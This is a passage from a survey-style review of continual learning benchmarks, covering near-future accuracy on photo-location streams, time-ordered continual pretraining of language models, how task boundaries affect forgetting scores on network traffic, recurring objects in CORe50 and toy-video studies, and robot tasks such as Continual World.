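Hammoud and colleagues proposed fixing this by testing the learner on photographs a little further ahead. They increased the distance until the blind classifier did no better than guessing, which took 256 photographs on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC, and called the accuracy at that distance near-future accuracy. If CLOC's photographs were spread evenly over the nine years, 16,384 of them would cover only about a day and a half. The world hardly changes in that time, but most people finish uploading their albums.

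With this measure, the ranking reversed. Learners that trained on the newest images lost much of their accuracy, while those that trained on random past images scored about the same as before, well above the others. Methods that remembered more also tended to do better on new photographs, which casts doubt on the idea that a learner must forget to adapt quickly. At least on these two streams, much of the apparent conflict between remembering and adapting came from the shortcut.

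The shortcut also complicates the real-time results. A method that skips batches learns from fewer photographs and misses the latest labels, which are the most useful ones for guessing the next. This may explain some of the penalty for slowness in Ghunaim and colleagues' ranking. But Hammoud and colleagues repeated the general comparison with near-future accuracy and a tight limit on computation. On CGLM, the two simplest methods came first. One of them, which uses frozen features to look up the most similar stored photographs, scored 29%. So the case for methods that need little computation holds up, although this experiment didn't include PoLRS, MIR or GSS.

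Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is incomplete, because it removes the link between successive labels but not other links between successive photographs, such as the same camera or weather. They also say it is unclear whether near-future accuracy measures rapid adaptation.

Albums are part of the real stream, so a photo service guessing locations would have good reason to use this shortcut. But it could look up the last label in a line of code, without a neural network, and it would rarely learn the right answer before the next photograph arrived. Testing 16,384 photographs ahead is equivalent to revealing each answer 16,384 photographs late, which arguably makes the test more realistic as well as harder to cheat on. In *BayesTTA* (2025), a vision-language model has to adapt to gradually changing images without any labels, so it has none to copy.

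CLEAR doesn't have this weakness. Guessing from past labels would score only about 9%, because each period contains equal numbers of all 11 classes and the learner is tested on a whole period at once. Storing mostly recent photographs still helped, raising accuracy on the next period from 89.5% to 91.1% in one comparison. So new data can be more useful than old data because it looks more like what comes next, even when past labels don't predict future ones. A natural order preserves both useful and accidental patterns, and researchers can't tell from a score which kind a learner used unless they also test a learner that ignores the input.

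### Ten years of the web

Language models also learn from old data, and then answer questions about the present. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained one small model on each year of web text from 2013 onwards and tested each model on the other years. The models predicted text less well the further it was from their training year, and they predicted later text less well than earlier text.

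They also tested 19 finished models on 12 dated sets of questions and other problems. A model's score on the latest year predicted its score on the following year better than its average over all past years did, with a typical error about a third smaller. This supports Lin and colleagues' case for testing on recent data and then on the data that follows. But scores don't always fall with time. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer scientific citations and better on newer news questions.

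Another problem with testing a finished model on the past is that its training data may include what happened next. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by training separate models on two-year slices of text. The system answers a dated question using only the models whose training data ends before that date. On a test with 10,000 questions, one version reduced errors that relied on future knowledge by up to 15%.

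*TiC-LM* (2025) is the largest time-ordered test of continual training. It applies to text an approach that *TiC-CLIP* (2023) used for captioned images. Li, Armandpour and colleagues collected 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. In their main experiments, they trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then divided the remaining token budget equally among the later months, which gave each about 2.9 billion tokens in the larger runs. After training on each month, they tested the model on held-out pages from every month. Following Cha and Cho's advice, they chose the settings using only the first ten months.

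For comparison, they trained a new model from scratch about every two years, on all the data up to that point. The table gives the logarithm of each method's perplexity minus that of a model trained on all the months, so lower is better:

| Method | Tokens (billions) | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 440 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
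| Half new data, half replay, with a shrinking learning rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

A difference of 0.082 means perplexity is about 8.5% higher. Training only on new data therefore gives the best results on the current month but causes clear forgetting. Replay removes almost all of this forgetting. Replay with a shrinking learning rate matches regular retraining on old pages and beats it on current ones, with 2.6 times less computation. The reduction depends on how often a company would otherwise retrain. In the larger runs, the final retrained model still scored slightly higher on 22 general tests of ability, with 50.6% against 50.1% for the best continually trained model.

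The right amount of replay depends on the length of the stream. *TiC-CLIP* recommended giving each past period the same share of the training data as the current one. After 114 months, the new month gets less than 1%, and Li and colleagues found that the model then learned it much less well.

Whether replay helps also depends on the subject. Replaying old pages for half of the training improved predictions of mathematics answers and of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It worsened predictions for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because many of the old pages date from before PyTorch existed. Replay caused a similar problem at Shopee. This problem can't appear in Split CIFAR-100, because its old pictures never go out of date.

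Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, seem to contradict the finding that models forget without replay. They trained six existing models further on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. Öncel and colleagues think this is mainly because web content repeats over time. Only about 30 to 40% of the addresses in their snapshots were new, so the training included a good deal of accidental replay.

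But Li and colleagues' snapshots also keep pages that reappear from month to month, and their models still forgot. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues tested how well a model predicts whole pages up to eleven years old, including their style and formatting, while Öncel and colleagues asked about facts in the news. When Li and colleagues tested models on names in Wikipedia articles, which is closer to testing facts, models without replay also performed well.

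An improved average can hide losses. OLMo2-7B, the model that gained most in Öncel and colleagues' experiment, improved by almost 17 points on true-or-false questions about earlier news. It went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Some of these changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, since there are only two possible answers, but the other right-to-wrong changes are facts that the model lost.

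## Network traffic divided into tasks in three ways

CLEAR and TiC-LM order their data by date, but their designers still chose where to divide it into tasks. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Nicolae Filat and colleagues tested how much that choice matters. They divided one stream of internet traffic into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and ran the same four methods on each version.

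The traffic comes from *CESNET-TimeSeries24* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2025), a 40-week record of a network that connects Czech universities, dormitories and other public institutions. It contains twelve measurements for each internet address every ten minutes. Filat and colleagues used the 100 addresses with the densest records. Their forecasting model takes two days of measurements as input and predicts the average duration of connections in the next ten minutes.

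Forty weeks of traffic contain 31 full tasks of 9 days, nine of 30 days or six of 44 days. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so any given task, such as the second, starts on the same weekday in all three versions. Within each task, 80% of the samples were for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 10% for testing.

In the table, error is the mean squared error multiplied by 1,000. Backward transfer is positive when error falls, so higher is still better. Forgetting compares the final error on a task with the lowest error the model reached on it earlier, so lower is better.

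| Task length | Method | Error | Backward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Ordinary training | 12.58 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 9 days | Replay | 13.04 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| 9 days | Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| 9 days | Distillation | 12.57 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 30 days | Ordinary training | 10.58 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 30 days | Replay | 10.88 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 30 days | Elastic weight consolidation | 10.77 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
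| 30 days | Distillation | 10.52 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 44 days | Ordinary training | 30.38 | −5.65 | 5.71 |
| 44 days | Replay | 30.88 | −1.95 | 2.15 |
| 44 days | Elastic weight consolidation | 26.95 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| 44 days | Distillation | 27.04 | 0.62 | −0.54 |

The ranking by error changes with task length. Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks, while distillation has the lowest with 9-day and 30-day tasks. But the best method's lead is never more than 0.09, and Filat and colleagues report no repeated runs, so another run might produce a different ranking. The change in the size of the errors is more convincing, because every method's error is 2.5 to 2.9 times as high with 44-day tasks as with 30-day tasks.

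The forgetting scores would lead to different practical advice depending on task length. With tasks of 9 or 30 days, ordinary training forgets almost nothing, so an engineer could reasonably decide that this stream needs no special method. With 44-day tasks, ordinary training forgets a lot, replay forgets less than half as much, and the other two methods don't forget at all.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Filat and colleagues divided the quantity to be predicted by its maximum in each task's training data, so moving the boundaries also changes the scale of the error. Longer tasks tend to have higher maximums, which should make errors look smaller, so the scaling probably doesn't explain the jump at 44 days. The three versions also test the model on different samples, and with only about six tasks, one difficult task can dominate the average.

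An equipment failure is one possible cause of the jump. Koumar and colleagues report that a monitoring probe was broken from 21 May to 4 June 2024, and the traffic it should have recorded is missing. If the tasks start on the first day of the data, the last full 44-day task runs from 16 May to 28 June and includes the whole failure. The last 9-day and 30-day tasks both start after the repair. A network that trained last on the faulty period might well do worse on earlier periods. Errors for each task would help test this explanation, but Filat and colleagues give only averages.

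There is firmer evidence that the way data is divided into tasks can determine whether a method reduces or increases forgetting. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, Jhajj and Lin (2025) used 272,115 facts, each linking two things by one of 237 relations. They divided the facts into four tasks, either by relation or at random, and ran each experiment five times. Elastic weight consolidation cut forgetting from 12.6% to 6.9% when they divided the facts by relation, but raised it from 2.8% to 5.1% when they divided them at random. Both differences are much larger than the variation between runs. However, the two divisions also put the facts in a different order, so the task boundaries alone may not be responsible.

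### Moving a boundary by one day

Filat and colleagues also compared the three divisions without training a model. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how much two tasks differ. This is the average distance values in one task would have to move to match the values in the other. Distances between adjacent tasks show how abruptly the learner has to adapt. Distances between tasks further apart show how much the traffic has changed from what the learner saw long before.

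They then moved each boundary by a random amount of up to a day and checked how much both sets of distances changed. A shift of a single day can matter. Suppose connections last 10 seconds on average, except on days 9 and 10, when they last 60 seconds. A boundary after day 9 gives two nine-day tasks, each with eight normal days and one unusual day. The distance between them is 0, so nothing seems to change from one task to the next.

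If the boundary moves one day earlier, the first task has eight normal days, and the second has ten days, two of them unusual. A fifth of the second task's values would have to change by 50 seconds to match the first, so the distance is 0.2 × 50 = 10 seconds. The same shift changes the distance less when tasks are longer. With two 44-day tasks and one unusual day on each side of the boundary, the distance would rise from 0 to only 2/45 × 50, or about 2.2 seconds.

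The real traffic follows the same pattern. Average sensitivity to small shifts was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, though it varied widely between addresses. The order stayed the same when Filat and colleagues moved every boundary by two days.

This check takes little compute, but it doesn't identify the division that gives the most trustworthy scores. The 44-day division is the least sensitive to small shifts in its boundaries, but its errors are far from those of the other two. Filat and colleagues argue that structural differences between divisions predict differences in scores, but their figures don't support this well. By their measure, the 30-day and 44-day divisions are the most alike, yet this pair has the largest gap in error for every method. They didn't train any models with the slightly shifted boundaries, so it is unknown whether a sensitive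 division gives unstable scores.

These results come from one network whose traffic rises and falls with university terms. The 100 addresses are also unusually busy. The average address in the full dataset has no traffic in more than 80% of the ten-minute intervals. The results show that task boundaries can matter a great deal on a natural stream, but the size of the effect could be very different for photographs or customer behaviour.

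### The stream, the cut and the learner

To sort out these effects, Korte and colleagues separate the stream (the sequence of data that actually arrives), the cut (its division into tasks) and the learner. The word "similar" means something different for each. Two days of traffic in the stream can contain similar data. The similarity of two tasks depends on where the cut places their boundaries. Two tasks may also be similar for the learner because the network uses the same weights for both.

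How data is divided into tasks can affect a score in two ways, one of which is through training. Methods such as elastic weight consolidation and distillation rely on the boundaries between tasks. In the traffic experiment, even ordinary training depended on them, because the model went through each task's data repeatedly before moving to the next.

The other way is through the scoring. Suppose a network learns from four weeks of data in a single pass and never uses the task boundaries. It scores 90% on each week just after learning it. At the end, it scores 50%, 60%, 70% and 90% on the four weeks, in order. If each week is a task, the scores on the first three have dropped by 40, 30 and 20 points, so average forgetting is 30 points.

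If each fortnight is a task instead, the network's accuracy on week 1 has already fallen to 70% by the end of the first task, so it scores (70 + 90) / 2 = 80% on the first fortnight. At the end it scores 55% on that fortnight, so forgetting is 25 points. The network's answers and its final average of 67.5% are the same in both cases.

In Korte and colleagues' own experiment, a small "student" network imitated a drifting "teacher". The tasks were 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points on the teacher's path. The student always had 10,000 training examples in total, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200.

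When the tasks were finer, the student better remembered the parts of the path that resembled its end, and reversing the order reversed this pattern. When the experimenters shuffled the 50 tasks, a task's place on the path no longer affected how well the student remembered it. Increasing the teacher's drift raised the error.

The comparison between 5 and 50 tasks changes the stream as well as the boundaries, by Korte and colleagues' definition, because a student with five tasks learns from only five versions of the teacher and none in between. A stricter test would train one student on one sequence and then score it with several sets of boundaries, as in the four-week example. Korte and colleagues predict that accuracy would stay the same and forgetting would change, but they didn't run this test.

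The experiment also used a single path, five random starting points and only ordinary training. It is good evidence that task size and order can change what a network retains, but it can't show how large the effect would be in a big model or with a method that reduces forgetting.

### When the order of tasks decides the score

In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how task order affects predictions of where road users will go next. They used four tasks, one for each kind of road layout, and trained each of four methods three times in each of the 24 possible orders.

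Most of the effect came from the first task. The urban merging task has 5,378 examples, while the other three have between 50,905 and 134,269. Networks that started with urban merging still had an average error of 21.5 metres after training on it. Their error fell as they learned the other tasks, to a final average of 1.28 metres, slightly better than the roughly 1.5 metres for networks that started with another task. Their backward transfer was an average improvement of 12.2 metres, nearly all of it recovery from the large initial error.

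Two task orders that differed only in their last two tasks produced exactly opposite rankings of the four methods by error on newly learned tasks. This reversal was mostly due to chance, since the differences arose mainly on the first task, which was the same in both orders, and the gap between the top two methods was smaller than the variation between runs. The small differences in Filat and colleagues' table could easily be due to chance too.

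The ranking by final error was much steadier. SyReM, a method that uses stored examples, had an average error of 1.08 metres, compared with 1.43 for the next best method. In 17 of the 24 orders, its lead was larger than the variation between runs.

Task similarity also affects forgetting. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports that forgetting increases when two similar tasks are further apart in the stream. On CIFAR-100, where random class orders usually give similar scores, *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) found more forgetting when the classes within each task resembled each other.

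### Scores that don't need boundaries

Some measures avoid the problem of where to put the boundaries, although each still leaves something for the experimenter to choose:

| Measure | Needs task boundaries? | What the experimenter still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each example before training on it | No | How far ahead to test |
| Final error on a fixed test set | No | Which periods to include and how to weight them |
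| Backward transfer and standard forgetting | Yes | Where the boundaries go |
| Windowed forgetting | No | The test sets and the length of the window |
| Change after training on the model's own predictions | No | The number of training steps and the measure of change |

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step to see what happens between task boundaries. They introduced windowed forgetting, which is the largest drop in accuracy on a test set within a given number of consecutive tests. On miniImageNet split into 20 tasks, plain replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%. But the lowest accuracy reached on each earlier task during training averaged only 0.5%, before partly recovering. Tests at the end of each task miss these drops, and the drops would be a serious problem for a system that must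 be used while it learns.

The last measure in the table, from *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025), involves training a model on its own predictions as if they were real data. These predictions contain no new information for the model, so if the training changes its behaviour on average, it must have lost information it already had. In a small test, the measure rose sharply when the task changed, but it was above zero even when the data never changed. It can show when a model is prone to forgetting, but not whether the lost information was useful, and its values aren't comparable between different kinds of problem.

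A drop in performance on old data isn't always a fault. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* distinguishes changes that add new situations from changes that make old answers wrong. If a university replaces a server, for example, a model should stop predicting the old server's traffic. A forgetting score means little unless the benchmark's designers say which kind of change the stream contains.

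Few benchmarks give enough detail to compare results. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 well-known ones, chosen as illustrations rather than as a representative sample. All 14 fix whether the learner knows the task and whether it gets a signal when the task changes, but only the robot benchmark LIBERO specifies how broad a range of experience each task covers. Most document how their designers made the tasks but not how similar the tasks are. None varies how abruptly the data shifts while keeping the way the learner encounters the data constant, so nobody can tell which of the two caused a result.

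For results to be comparable, a benchmark report should give the exact order of the data, the rule for placing boundaries, and which parts of the method use those boundaries. Li and colleagues also recommend reporting the error for each starting task and the final error alongside backward transfer. Repeated runs are essential when the gaps between methods are small.

Filat and colleagues could set aside the same test days in all three versions of the traffic data, report the error in seconds for each day, and score every trained model with all three sets of task boundaries. If the daily errors still differed between models trained on 30-day and 44-day tasks, the division must have changed what the models learned. If only the forgetting scores differed, the cause would be the scoring.

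## Videos of objects that appear again and again

In the standard split image tests, old classes never reappear in later training. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues, 2021) calls this the no-repetition constraint. Outside these tests, repetition is common. Internet traffic largely repeats from one week to the next, and in most homes and workplaces people see the same objects again and again. The same cup turns up on the table, in the sink and in the dishwasher, at a different angle each time.

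Cossu and colleagues argue that barring classes from reappearing exaggerates forgetting and makes replay look more necessary than it is. They also question the goal of such tests, since remembering something that never occurs again may be pointless. Korte and colleagues similarly argue that remembering the past is worthwhile only to the extent that the future resembles it. Tests in which classes never reappear, however, treat every class as equally worth remembering.

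### CORe50: fifty objects, eleven sessions

*CORe50* (Lomonaco and Maltoni, 2017) contains videos of 50 household objects of ten kinds, including cups, scissors and remote controls. In each video, someone holds an object at arm's length and slowly turns it in front of a camera that films from their point of view. The videos were recorded in 11 sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors, with different backgrounds and lighting. Each video lasts 15 seconds, or about 300 frames, and the full collection has about 165,000 frames. The hand often hides part of the object, and the program that crops the frames sometimes cuts a piece off. Lomonaco and Maltoni left these errors in because they consider them unavoidable.

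The learner has to name the individual object, so it must tell five similar cups apart. Three sessions are for testing. The other eight provide 400 training videos, which arrive in one of three ways:

| Test | What arrives in each task | Tasks | How often an object returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New views | All 50 objects, filmed in one new session | 8 | In every task |
| New objects | Ten objects at first, then five at a time, each with all eight of its videos | 9 | Never |
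| Both | One video each of ten objects at first, then of five at a time | 79 | Seven times, at random points |

When later tasks showed new views of the same objects, ordinary training was only slightly less accurate than retraining on all the videos so far, although it needed a carefully chosen learning rate and early stopping in each task. The network completely forgot the old objects when later tasks introduced new ones.

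The combined test is the closest to daily life. Each object appears in about one task in ten, and the network trains on other things in between. Ordinary training failed here too. Lomonaco and Maltoni also tried a method that freezes the lower layers and protects the output weights of each object, but it reached only about half the accuracy of full retraining, so occasional repetition wasn't enough for either method to learn the objects well.

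At test time, combining the network's answers over 40 to 50 video frames, or about two seconds, also made them more accurate. Combining answers across images is fairer here than on Split CIFAR-100, because a robot looking at a cup sees many views of it in a row. If the learner isn't told when the object changes, a much longer window starts to mix frames of different objects.

The later dataset for the *IROS 2019 Lifelong Robotic Vision Challenge* records how much the lighting, clutter and visible part of the object vary in homes, offices, a campus and a mall, so that researchers can see which of these causes a failure. The *3rd Continual Learning Workshop Challenge* (2022) used first-person video and added detection, in which the learner must find the object in the picture as well as name it. Views of an object being handled can also replace some of the labels. In *A Computational Account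 Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (2023), a network learned useful features when the only training signal was that different views showed the same object.

### Two hundred toys, once or ten times

Stojanov, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Object Learning from Contiguous Views*, directly varied how many times each object reappeared. They modelled a baby at play, who picks up a toy, turns it around, puts it down and later picks it up again. Their program renders 200 three-dimensional toys. Each exposure is a 100-frame video of a single toy turning above a floor cluttered with others. After each exposure, they tested the network on new views of every toy it had seen so far.

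When each toy appeared once, accuracy fell over the stream for every method. When each appeared ten times in random order, accuracy fell at first and then rose, and most methods ended close to the accuracy of a network trained on all the data at once. One version of iCaRL did not improve, possibly because distillation stopped it from learning from the new views.

As in split image tests, part of the early fall comes from the growing number of toys to choose from. That number stays fixed once every toy has appeared, so the later rise must come from better recognition. Seeing the toys again helped, but most of the methods also stored 600 images for replay. In a smaller test with 50 toys, though, iCaRL without distillation came close to joint training with only 50 stored images, an average of one per toy.

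Ten exposures also provide ten times as many images. A comparison with one exposure ten times as long would show how much of the benefit comes from seeing the object return. The extra images may matter too. In a version with CIFAR photographs, where each of 20 classes appeared 50 times, improvement slowed once the network had seen all the available pictures.

An object's reappearance is also less useful if the learner doesn't recognise the object. Stojanov and colleagues removed the labels, so the network had to determine whether each toy was new or familiar. It discovered a smaller share of the toys as the collection grew, and its accuracy was lower when the exposures were shorter. The unlabelled task is closer to real play, in which adults seldom name the toy a baby is holding.

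### Replay supplied by the world

Recurrence works for much the same reason as replay. When a cup reappears, training on it moves the shared weights back towards settings that work for cups, as training on a stored picture would. If new objects appear in the same task, the network can also learn to tell them from the cup. Recurrence needs no storage and supplies new views of the object, but the learner can't control which objects return or when.

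Cossu and colleagues suggest dividing each class's images among the tasks in which it appears, so that a class that recurs more often doesn't also supply more data. A class with 100 images that appears in four tasks contributes 25 to each. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) built streams like this from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They increased the number of classes per task in steps, from the usual split test to a stream where every task contains every class.

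Replay's lead shrank as repetition increased, although most other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. On Tiny-ImageNet, distillation eventually overtook replay. The total number of images stayed the same, so extra data can't explain the change. However, tasks with more classes also let the network compare more classes at once, which would help even if no class were repeated.

Hemati and colleagues made a stream of 500 tasks in which each class, once introduced, had a 20% chance of appearing in any later task. Replay was about 25 points ahead of ordinary training after 100 tasks but only 7 points ahead after 500, so a benchmark that stopped at 100 would have greatly overstated replay's importance. Early in the stream, the network's accuracy on a class dropped to zero as soon as the class was missing from a task. Later, the network retained much more.

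Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked at what a network retains about classes between their appearances. Five CIFAR-100 classes came back every fifth task, and the tasks in between used other classes whose pixels had been scrambled. Before each return, the network seemed to have forgotten the five classes entirely. Yet after a single pass through their training images it did well on them again, a quick recovery that the usual forgetting scores miss. It also tended to do better with each return.

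Recurrence can also change which method looks best. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, compared 14 methods on CIFAR-100. Both of the streams below begin with a large task of 50 classes. In one, the other classes then arrive five at a time and never return. In the other, 99 small tasks follow, and each class has a 15% chance of being in any of them. The scores are percentages correct, averaged over the stream:

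| Method | Without returns | With returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.2 | 36.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| PASS, which stores average features for each class and keeps training the network | 62.1 | 30.2 |
| FeTrIL, which stores average features and freezes the network | 61.4 | 46.5 |
| Horde, which combines several frozen networks | 62.9 | 54.4 |
| Joint training | 73.9 | 69.8 |

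PASS falls from 48 points above ordinary training to 6 points below it. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that the averages it stores are inaccurate when only some of a class's images are available at a time, and that later training builds on the error. Ordinary training did well only when they kept the output weights of absent classes fixed. Otherwise the model soon favoured the classes it had been trained on last.

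Besides having returns, the second stream has many more tasks than the first, the tasks are smaller, and its first task has half as many images. Tscheschner and colleagues also took the methods' main settings from the test without returns. The table is therefore good evidence that a ranking from a split test may not hold on a long stream with returns, but it doesn't show that the returns alone changed the ranking.

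The method Horde grew out of an entry to a 2023 competition on streams with returning classes. Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues (2024) report in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* that entrants could not store any images. Training several copies of a network on different but overlapping groups of classes and combining their answers worked well. This would be impossible on an ordinary split test, where the groups never overlap.

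### Rare objects and long gaps

Recurrence makes the problem too easy if everything comes back often enough, because the stream is then hardly different from shuffled data, which ordinary training can handle. This is largely the case for common objects, but rare classes can be absent for a very long time even in a stream full of repetition. If a class has probability p of appearing in each task, the chance that it is absent for 20 tasks in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. That is about 1% when p is 0.2, 12% when p is 0.1 and 82% when p is 0.01.

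In their 2023 study, Hemati and colleagues tested this with a stream in which 90% of the CIFAR-100 classes returned in every task and the other 10% had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so. The last column gives accuracy on the classes missing from the final task, all of which were rare ones:

| Method | All classes | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| Replay, storing a random sample of the stream | 57.7 | 11.4 |
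| Replay, storing an equal share of each class | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| Replay, storing more of the rare classes | 60.8 | 52.2 |

The best version of replay is ten times as accurate as ordinary training on the absent classes, but replay improves average accuracy only slightly. Replaying a random sample of the stream helps little, because most of the sampled images would have recurred anyway.

Lesort and colleagues used a wider range of frequencies in a stream of 1,000 tasks. Near the end, their narrowest network scored 41.4% on classes that appeared in at least 10% of the tasks, 15.4% on classes in 1% to 10%, and 0.2% on classes in 0.1% to 1%. A wider network scored 32.0% on the middle group but only 1.6% on the last. Classes in the last group appeared between one and ten times in the whole stream, so the network may never have learned some of them properly. Testing each class right after its last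 appearance would show how much of the low accuracy was due to forgetting.

They also used this pattern to save computation by replaying only the classes that return once every 10 to 100 tasks. This added 21% to the computation, while they estimate that replaying every absent class would have added 873%. It also did better than replaying random classes with the same amount of computation.

When Tscheschner and colleagues made some classes return more often than others, no method lost more than about 2 points. But the classes' chances of returning averaged 15% and would almost never have been below 1%, so the stream had no really rare classes. Researchers could add rare objects to object-video tests by holding a few back for dozens of tasks, then report accuracy separately for each length of absence.

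### What babies see and how adults practise

Stojanov and colleagues gave each toy exactly ten exposures, but in everyday life some objects appear far more often than others. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of 87 mealtimes from cameras worn by 14 babies aged 7 to 11 months. They counted how often each individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window appeared. On average, the most frequent object in a category accounted for 48% of a baby's views of that category, and the top three accounted for 78%. The baby saw the others only occasionally.

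Ramirez and colleagues mention an earlier diary study of a one-year-old whose experience of "duck" came mostly from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Even so, babies of about this age can recognise unfamiliar members of common categories. To test whether such uneven experience could be enough for this, the researchers trained three kinds of network from scratch on small image sets. Some sets had many views of a few objects or animals and a few views of others, while the rest divided the same number of images evenly. Every network recognised new individuals slightly better after training on the uneven sets, with both sources of images.

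The networks did not learn the categories one after another, so this result doesn't show that uneven recurrence prevents forgetting. It also doesn't show that babies generalise for the same reason, and Ramirez and colleagues say experiments with infants are still needed. The recordings are better evidence about what a realistic stream should contain. If a benchmark for a household robot has five cups, one should probably appear about as often as the other four together.

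In 2018, Flesch and colleagues found that adults learned better from blocked practice, which finishes one task before starting another, while neural networks learned better from mixed practice. Split image tests are an extreme form of blocked practice, so a network's failure on them needn't mean that the order itself makes learning impossible. But adults have decades of prior experience and a network that starts from random weights has none, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from that experience and how much from the way people learn.

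Blocked practice is not always best for people either. Research on the spacing effect has found that people often remember material better when repetitions are spread out than when they are massed together. Korte and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which the similarity of the tasks affected how well blocked and mixed practice worked, as it does in human learning. They treat blocked and mixed practice as two points in a range of schedules that also differ in how many times material returns and how far apart the returns are. An experiment that compares only those two could therefore miss the schedule that suits a learner best.

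## Robot tasks: Continual World and LIBERO

Unlike a learner that only watches videos, a robot can change the situation it has to deal with next. If it pushes a cup the wrong way, it may tip the cup over and then have to handle it lying on its side. In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) argue that methods built for sorting images into a growing list of classes may fail on problems like this. The group includes Vincenzo Lomonaco, who co-created CORe50, and Gido van de Ven, who helped define the three scenarios. They accept that split image tests are useful, but object to claims of general progress based on those tests alone. They support their argument with worked cases, not experiments.

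### Problems without a list of tasks

Reading facial expressions is the case closest to ordinary classification. One common description of a face records which of 12 muscle regions are active. A method such as iCaRL stores the examples nearest to the average of each class, so it needs the data to be divided into classes. If every combination of active muscles counted as a class, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 classes. With 32 regions there would be about 4.3 billion, and most would have no photographs. Treating all faces as a single class doesn't help, because the average of a smile and a frown represents neither.

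In another case, a robot arm pushes a closed box towards a target, touching it at a single point. The box slides straight only if the arm pushes along a line through its centre of mass, and otherwise it turns. The contents are hidden and differ from box to box, so the robot has to work out the centre of mass from how the box moves, as a person would. The centre of mass can be anywhere in the box, so there is no list of tasks to learn one by one, and no moment when one task ends and the next begins.

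Distillation, which holds a network to its earlier answers, has a drawback here whether it is strong or weak. Suppose the robot has handled only two boxes with most of their weight on the left, and learned to push them 6 cm left of the middle when 8 cm would have been right. Strong distillation would preserve the mistake even after the robot had handled many similar boxes, while weak distillation would let the robot correct the mistake but also forget kinds of box it no longer handles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that some forgetting is desirable, and that a method should protect old answers more in some regions than in others.

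Their third case is an arm whose hand must stay on the surface of a sphere, for example to avoid a collision. Written as a formula, the penalty in elastic weight consolidation is

Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, θᵢ is its value now, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The method assumes that weights with a low penalty still give acceptable outputs. A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Let the sphere have a radius of 1, let three weights directly set the hand's three coordinates, and let every F be 1. The old position is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is on the sphere because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

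- Moving to (0.7, 0.8, 0) costs 0.1² = 0.01. The hand is now √1.13 ≈ 1.06 from the centre, which is forbidden.
- Moving to (0.8, 0.6, 0) costs 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The hand is still exactly 1 from the centre, which is allowed.

The formula penalizes the allowed position eight times as much as the forbidden one. Other values of F wouldn't reverse the order, because the formula treats each weight separately and the rule depends on all three together. One remedy is to have the network output two angles, like latitude and longitude, so that every possible output is a point on the sphere. Mitchell and colleagues think such re-encodings might make existing methods work, but say that someone still has to demonstrate it. The designer also has to know the constraint in advance.

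Replay has a different weakness, which is that it can miss rare but important events. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build walls against an early rush of small attackers, so among good players the rush seldom happens or succeeds. A memory of past games would contain very few of these rushes, even though they are the reason players build walls.

### Continual World: ten jobs for a simulated arm

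In *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021), the learner acts by controlling a simulated robot arm. It learns ten tasks in turn, such as hammering, closing a tap and placing an object on a shelf. At each step it receives 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects, with no camera images, and outputs four numbers that move the hand and work the gripper. It trains by reinforcement learning for a million steps on each task. The main sequence, CW20, goes through the same ten tasks twice.

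Wołczyk and colleagues thought that researchers had concentrated too much on forgetting, so they made forward transfer the central goal. Their measure is

forward transfer on task i = (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / (1 − Bᵢ).

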